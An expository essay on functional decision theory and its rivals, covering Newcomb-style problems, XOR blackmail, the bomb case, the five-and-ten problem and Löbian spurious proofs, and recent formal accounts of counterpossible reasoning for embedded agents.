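The formulas combine two separate choices. An agent can suppose something by conditioning or by intervening, and she can suppose either an act or an output of her decision function.

| | Suppose the act | Suppose the function's output |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | EDT | No agreed definition |
| **Intervene** | CDT | FDT |

The distinction between indicative and subjunctive conditionals separates EDT from CDT, but not CDT from FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), who defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe EDT as using "indicative supposition" and CDT as using "subjunctive supposition". FDT also uses subjunctive supposition, but with a different antecedent. CDT uses "if I were to take one box", while FDT uses "if my decision function were to return 'one box'".

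In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz complains that they often conflate these antecedents. Suppose the opaque box is empty. In ordinary English, if you were to take only that box, you would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as though you would get a million. Schwarz grants that a backtracking reading can make this true, but recommends that they drop all claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act. They could then defend FDT without defending a doubtful account of English.

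Yudkowsky and Soares mention the missing combination, conditioning on the function's output, in a footnote. They couldn't define it because they had no definition of conditional probability that works for mathematically false statements, such as the statement that the function returns "both boxes" when it in fact returns "one box".

A definition might not give FDT's proponents what they want anyway. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers an informal version of FDT in which you ask how much money you would expect to have if you learned that your algorithm takes one box. Suppose a predictor looks only at whether you carry a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that your algorithm takes one box would still be evidence that you lack the gene, so this version recommends taking one box. FDT recommends taking both, because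 the gene doesn't depend on your algorithm's output. Conditioning on that output would bring back EDT's trouble with common causes.

### Newcomb's problem under FDT

If the predictor models the agent and is right 99% of the time, setting the function's output changes the prediction along with the act. FDT therefore gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. EDT would count any correlation between the act and the money, but FDT counts this one only because the prediction depends on the same function as the act.

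Someone who follows FDT can work out that she will take one box and that the million is almost certainly there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still won't take both, because she evaluates this change of mind in the same way as her original choice. For her to take both boxes, her function would have to return "both boxes", and the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her own answer changing while an accurate model of her gives the old one, though she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

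### XOR blackmail

Newcomb's problem separates FDT from CDT. To separate it from EDT as well, Yudkowsky and Soares use a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest, infallible and greedy finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. According to the letter, the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true (logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR):

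- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

Given that the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is free of termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that it is infested. EDT recommends paying, because the expected loss is $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. The tickle defence doesn't help, because paying would be equally strong evidence even if she knew her own desires perfectly. Yet paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, and anyone able to write such letters could keep taking money from people who follow EDT.

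CDT recommends refusing, since paying has no effect on whether she has termites and refusing saves $1,000. FDT also recommends refusing, but by a different calculation. Suppose the chance of termites was 1% before any letter arrived. If her function returns "pay" on seeing the letter, she will get the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it returns "refuse", she will get the letter only when she has termites, and her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

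CDT and FDT give different answers if she refuses, finds the termites and wonders what would have happened if she had paid. According to CDT, the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and she would have lost another $1,000, so an infallible predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter, but the termites would still have been there. FDT therefore backtracks selectively, changing the past prediction, which depends on her function, while holding the past infestation fixed.

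In the situation she imagines under FDT, she also never pays, because no letter comes. Schwarz points out that this rules out reading FDT as a theory about what would happen if she paid. "If she were to pay, she would pay" is trivially true. She must instead suppose that the function returns "pay" for a letter she may never receive.

### Leaving visible money behind

FDT's treatment of observations has its strangest result when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent does see both boxes full. Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

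FDT tells her to leave the $1,000. The output she intervenes on is the one her function gives on seeing a full box, and that output affects whether she sees a full box at all. Assume that she would take both boxes if she found the million missing:

- On seeing the million, the function returns "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- On seeing the million, the function returns "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

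She can see the million, yet the calculation for taking both boxes gives a 99% weight to its not being there.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by pointing out that followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves in advance to take one box. They also compare it to a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver who is very good at spotting lies finds someone dying in the desert. She will rescue the person only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 once they are safely in town. Many people think the survivor should pay, although the rescue is over by then, just as the million is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently only because of how the stories are told.

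Followers of FDT do usually leave with more money, because they usually find the million in the box. Schwarz objects that this isn't the only way to compare the theories. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand, and not on which theory she follows. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. A causal decision theorist can also reply that what is in the box is no longer up to her.

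### The bomb

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would choose the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and you have read in a note that she predicted you would choose the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example.

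FDT recommends the left box. If your function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there, and you would save $100. FDT therefore violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy this principle.

The description doesn't say what the simulated version of you saw. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that if the simulation saw an empty left box, a real bomb would mean that the predictor had made her one mistake, and the commenter's version of the theory would then recommend the right box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) rules out this possibility by stipulating that the prediction was about what you would do on seeing the bomb.

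Defenders of FDT mostly accept the conclusion. In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn calculates that choosing left is correct unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion, because the policy saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in a trillion trillion. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and calls the bet irrational. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back the bet, the person looking at the bomb can still choose the other box.

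*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a later defence, compares the case with a company that refuses to pay ransoms so that hackers won't bother attacking it. Very occasionally, a hacker misjudges the company and attacks anyway, and the company loses its data. The post concludes that critics are judging the single bad case while defenders are judging the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right. MacAskill would evaluate both, but separately. He thinks that a person can have good reason to become someone who pays the driver or takes one box, even though the act itself is irrational. This seems the more natural description of the bomb case, because it explains why the policy is attractive without requiring anyone to take the box with the bomb to save $100.

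### Which systems compute the same function?

FDT has a different problem if nobody can say when two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours has one. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign of the result. If it means "positive", the calculator computes the same function as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks the physical machine doesn't settle which description is correct. Whether Newcomb's predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how we interpret her simulation.

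The opposite problem arises when we interpret systems generously. If we can match physical states to steps of a computation freely enough, some part of the US economy might count as running your decision function. To suppose that the function had a different output, you would then have to suppose that the economy was different too.

Many predictors also don't need to model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where you come from. Under FDT, this is presumably mere correlation, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes. Demski is willing to accept that recommendation in many such cases. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

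Bentham's Bulldog sharpens this point with two predictors who always agree, one of which checks for a gene while the other runs a simulation. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the prediction comes from the gene test and one box if it comes from the simulation. Suppose both predictors send their forecasts to the machine that fills the box, and it uses whichever arrives first. It is hard to believe that your choice should depend on which forecast arrived first.

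A defender of functional decision theory can answer that the agreement between the predictors is a coincidence. If your function had returned something else, the simulation would have changed but the gene wouldn't have. A causal decision theorist makes the same kind of distinction between causes and perfect correlations. This answer works only if there is a fact about what would have changed, which is the point in dispute.

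*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without a general definition of "same function". It treats two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. The two calculators are clearly equivalent, since the relabelling just adds or removes a minus sign. An agent starts with CDT's recommendation and departs from it only when she finds a probable equivalence that she can check and use to her advantage. She might check it by inspecting the code, or by testing both processes on many inputs and looking for a difference. She can ignore the possibility that a person's brain is equivalent to the US economy, because nobody has found a usable equivalence between them.

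This gives an agent something to do in practice, but it also means that two people facing the same predictor can rightly choose differently because one of them is better at finding equivalences. The post accepts this, and also that the advice can switch at several points as a crude predictor becomes more sophisticated. MacAskill finds such jumps implausible. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has them, since a tiny change can put one option ahead of another. That explains switches between nearly tied options, but here the options can be hundreds of thousands of dollars apart, unless the agent is unsure whether the predictor models her, in which case the expected values can change gradually.

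Yudkowsky and Soares leave the general question open. Their formula takes the graph of subjunctive dependence as given, much as CDT takes a causal graph as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for non-causal dependencies. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) still listed it as the biggest one. Demski doubts that CDT is much better off. A robot playing against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to learn that the two always move together than that they run on separate computers. But observing that the copies always match would only show what happens when both run the function as it is. FDT's graph also has to specify what would follow if the function returned something it mathematically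 cannot return.

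## When the antecedent is logically impossible

A working calculator returns 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The screen might show 7337 if someone dropped the calculator or installed a different program, but its present program can't return 7337 for that input, for the same reason that 6288 and 1048 can't add up to 7337. Similarly, if a decision function returns "one box" for a certain input, then "this function returns 'both boxes' for this input" contradicts mathematics. A counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true is called a counterpossible. It is also a logical counterfactual if its antecedent contradicts logic or mathematics, as this one does.

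CDT can usually avoid logically impossible antecedents because it supposes a different act. On Lewis's account, a small miracle in a person's brain or a machine's circuits produces that act without changing any mathematical facts. This doesn't help FDT, which supposes that the decision function returns a different output. A flipped bit changes what one machine does but not what its function returns, so a predictor's model of the function would still give the original answer.

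Conditional probabilities can be undefined for an agent that can work out its own output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. If such an agent knows that it won't do A, then P(B|A) is 0/0. This is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own source code should already be certain what it will do.

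The Stalnaker–Lewis account gives a useless answer when the antecedent is impossible, because it makes every such conditional (a "counterpossible") trivially true. Stalnaker evaluates the consequent at an absurd world, where everything is true. Lewis counts the conditional as true because there is no world where the antecedent holds, and so none where it holds and the consequent fails. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) illustrates this with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, and false that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. The standard account makes both true. If my function cannot return "both boxes", the account also makes true both "If my function returned 'both boxes', I would get $1,001,000" and "If my function returned 'both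 boxes', I would get $1,000."

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept this result because it keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong. It is incompatible with FDT, because an FDT agent has to tell good outputs from bad ones. People also seem able to reason about impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. We can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, and that description would seem just as sensible after a proof that P ≠ NP.

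### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two programs that can refer to each other's source code:

- **Universe:** If the agent returns 10, return 10. If the agent returns 5, return 5.
- **Agent:** Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, take 5. Otherwise, take 10.

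If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though taking the $10 pays $10. It does this because of the sentence "If I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0", which I'll call S.

The proof of S uses Löb's theorem, a result from 1955 about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the sentence itself. The argument goes as follows:

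1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if I take 10 I get 0" has a false antecedent. In the logic that the agent uses, this makes it true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this too, because it has the source code of both programs.
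5. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The problem is that the conditional in S is the material conditional of textbook logic, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. The agent makes the antecedent false by acting on the conditional, so what it proved is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought won't correct it, because the agent's logic contains no mistake.

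They admit to cheating slightly, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Suppose the agent instead looked for any proof of what both acts pay, trying short proofs first, and then took the better act according to that proof. It would take the $10 here, because the real payoffs are very easy to prove. But if we replace the universe with a more convoluted program that does the same thing, the proof of the real payoffs gets longer and the spurious proof doesn't, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

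People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", and still see that taking the $5 would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant's point is that nobody can yet say formally what people are doing when they consider an act they know they won't perform, not that intelligent machines will take the $5.

### Uncertainty and random exploration

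No real agent is certain what it will do, if only because hardware can fail. Any probability above 0 makes conditioning on an action well defined, but the answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose that the left path pays $5, the right path pays $10 and the damage costs $1,000. Conditional on going right, the agent expects to lose $990, so it goes left. The estimate stays accurate because the agent acts on it and so goes right only when damaged. Uncertainty doesn't always block spurious proofs either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still rely on one when reasoning about that case.

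The agent could instead occasionally try each act at random and learn from the results. It mustn't be able to tell when it is about to do this, or it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. Over many similar problems, it would learn that taking the $10 bill pays $10.

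Random exploration can give misleading results when somebody is predicting the agent. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, you are applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read your source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft may turn out well for you, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But if you routinely stole, you wouldn't get the job. Exploration shows what happens when the act changes and the interviewer's prediction doesn't. CDT uses that comparison, but FDT requires knowing what would happen if the function itself returned "steal", which random departures from the function can't show.

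### Logical graphs and proof search

Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of directly working out the consequences of a different output. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under CDT, if the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. But the two can't act differently, because they run the same algorithm.

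Their first attempt is a logical graph, which has a node for the shared algorithm and arrows from it to both players' acts. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives the agent a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives a payoff of 1. The graph can also include chance. If the opponent matches the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting.

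In these examples, a person who already understands the situation draws the arrows. A general method would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even if the opponent's version were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also need a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms that correlate with it but don't refer to it. Soares and Fallenstein have no such rule, and they aren't sure it makes sense to ask which laws of logic a program would violate by returning a different output.

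Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt does not use the graph. The environment is itself a program that contains the agent, so a proof about the environment covers the agent's algorithm wherever it appears. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an act for which the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if the agent does this, that outcome follows", and it returns the first such act it finds. Against the copy, it finds no proof that either act gives 3, then finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, so it returns cooperation. No computer could run this procedure in general, because it requires determining whether a proof exists at all. They intend it as a definition of the best act.

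The proofs still use the material conditional, which causes trouble even in simple cases. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low give outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it wrongly concludes that Med is best.

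The search does work in one important case, where the program under analysis is the procedure itself. If arithmetic could prove that the procedure won't choose Med, it would also prove that choosing Med gives 3. Since the procedure looks for the best outcome first, it would then choose either Med, which contradicts the proof, or another act that provably gives 3, in which case it does get 3 because it performs that act. If arithmetic can't rule out any act in advance, no false antecedent can produce a spurious proof. The five-and-ten agent rejects an act because a spurious proof makes it look bad, but in this search a spurious proof can only make an act look as good as possible.

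This success is narrow. If the environment involves chance, there may be no proof that an act leads to any particular outcome. The axioms may also be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

### "Whatever algorithm I use"

The five-and-ten problem looks easy to a designer, who can imagine putting a different program in the agent's place. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT's supposition can be understood the same way. The number of planets could have been odd, even though it is eight and eight couldn't have been odd. Similarly, a person who uses a function that returns "one box" could have used one that returns "both boxes", even though the first function couldn't have returned "both boxes" itself. If "my decision algorithm" means "whatever algorithm I use", then FDT's antecedent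 is contingent, and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible.

Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading arguably preserves FDT's main recommendations. Had you used an algorithm that takes both boxes, Newcomb's predictor would very likely have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. A different algorithm wouldn't have changed whether you were born with a lesion that causes cancer. The reading also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes how they make decisions.

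The contingent reading, however, loses part of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. If a calculator here ran a different program, the aliens' calculator would still display 7336, whereas FDT is supposed to link the two outputs. The reading keeps the link to Newcomb's predictor, because she studied whatever algorithm you had, but it doesn't link systems with no shared history.

The antecedent is again impossible for an agent that is certain it would be using the same algorithm even if that algorithm's output were different. Kocurek suggests that a person might have this certainty after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, as might a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that they would follow it whatever it recommended. Such certainty is more plausible in an artificial agent that can read its own source code. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have such agents in mind, since their formula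 intervenes on the output of FDT itself.

### Three accounts of impossible suppositions

Kocurek considers three families of theories for agents of this kind. One adds impossible worlds to the Stalnaker–Lewis ordering, so that an impossible antecedent also has closest worlds. Daniel Nolan proposed that every possible world should count as closer than any impossible one. FDT would need a different ordering, because a world where the agent uses a different algorithm is possible and so would always be closer than a world where the same algorithm returns something else.

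Grounding accounts extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that couldn't have been otherwise and arrows from facts to whatever they explain. These accounts come closest to FDT's own graphs, and both need some independent way to decide where the arrows go.

The remaining approach reinterprets words instead of using impossible worlds. Someone who says that there would be nine planets if Pluto were a planet need only imagine a different use of "planet", not a different solar system. An agent could likewise consider interpretations on which "my function returns 'both boxes'" is true, and check what else is true on them. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, this produces the same logic as impossible worlds. Kocurek thinks it also explains how people could know that a counterpossible is true, since they already know how to reason about alternative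 interpretations. He concedes that context determines which interpretations are reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, that leaves open whether to reinterpret the predictor's model along with the agent's function, and the agent's choice depends on the answer.

All three accounts have to yield probabilities for FDT to calculate expected utilities. Schwarz worries that supposing the impossible could violate the axioms of probability. If you suppose "A and not-A", then A and not-A should both have probability 1, but the axioms require the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Kocurek answers that this confuses two uses of "not". Under the supposition, the agent's "not" may stop working in the classical way, so the agent can accept both A and "not-A". The theorist who describes the agent keeps the classical "not", and can consistently say that A has probability 1 and its classical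 negation has probability 0. This keeps the probabilities consistent, but it doesn't determine how probable a full box is if the agent's function returns "both boxes".

### Recent formal work

Huang and Wen's logic, published in June 2026, distinguishes metaphysical from logical impossibility. They treat "gold has atomic number 50" as metaphysically impossible, because having atomic number 79 is essential to gold. But the sentence doesn't contradict logic, so people can still use classical logic to work out what would follow, for example that gold would still be a metal. They class squaring the circle as logically impossible, so they evaluate conditionals about it at "anti-logical" worlds, where the classical laws can fail.

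The stronger of their two systems requires every antecedent, even a contradiction, to select at least one world. Conditionals with impossible antecedents are then no longer automatically true, and the sentence about the Afghan children can be false. But at an anti-logical world, the modeler assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. If we used the system for Newcomb's problem, we could say that the opaque box is empty in the world where the function returns "both boxes", but we could equally say that it is full.

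*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem from machine learning. Its agents predict their own acts along with everything else, and choose by conditioning, as in EDT. The paper sets FDT aside as hard to formalise in this setting. Conditioning on defection fails once an agent becomes certain that it will cooperate, so the paper defines the missing values as limits. In the game against a copy, "both cooperate" gets a probability of 1 − ε and "both defect" gets a probability of ε, where ε shrinks towards 0. As long as ε is above 0, the copy is certain to defect if the agent does, so in the limit, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

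The limit replaces 0/0 with a number, but that number depends on the choice of sequence. If the shrinking ε were assigned to "I defect and the copy cooperates", the agent would end up just as certain of mutual cooperation, but would value defecting at 3.

To give all the agents the same values, Meulemans and colleagues add an "externally provided" probability distribution over the ways the agents might be related, for example through genetic kinship or a designer's constraints. This distribution supplies the conditional probabilities that the agents' actual behaviour leaves undefined. The links between agents are assumed, as they are in FDT's graph.

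Elsewhere in the paper, agents come to believe in such links because they prefer simpler hypotheses, and two copies of one agent take roughly half as much information to describe as two different agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies that initially give enough weight to being identical may defect for a while, notice that their moves always match, and cooperate from then on. If they give too little weight to being identical, they defect forever.

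Learning doesn't reliably correct beliefs about acts that an agent never performs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, when agents must also learn what rewards their acts bring, any deterministic behaviour can be stable given suitable beliefs about the alternatives. For example, an agent that expects disaster if it changes course will never change course and find out whether it was right. They recommend more active exploration, which would teach an agent what the $10 bill is worth but could still teach the security guard that stealing pays.
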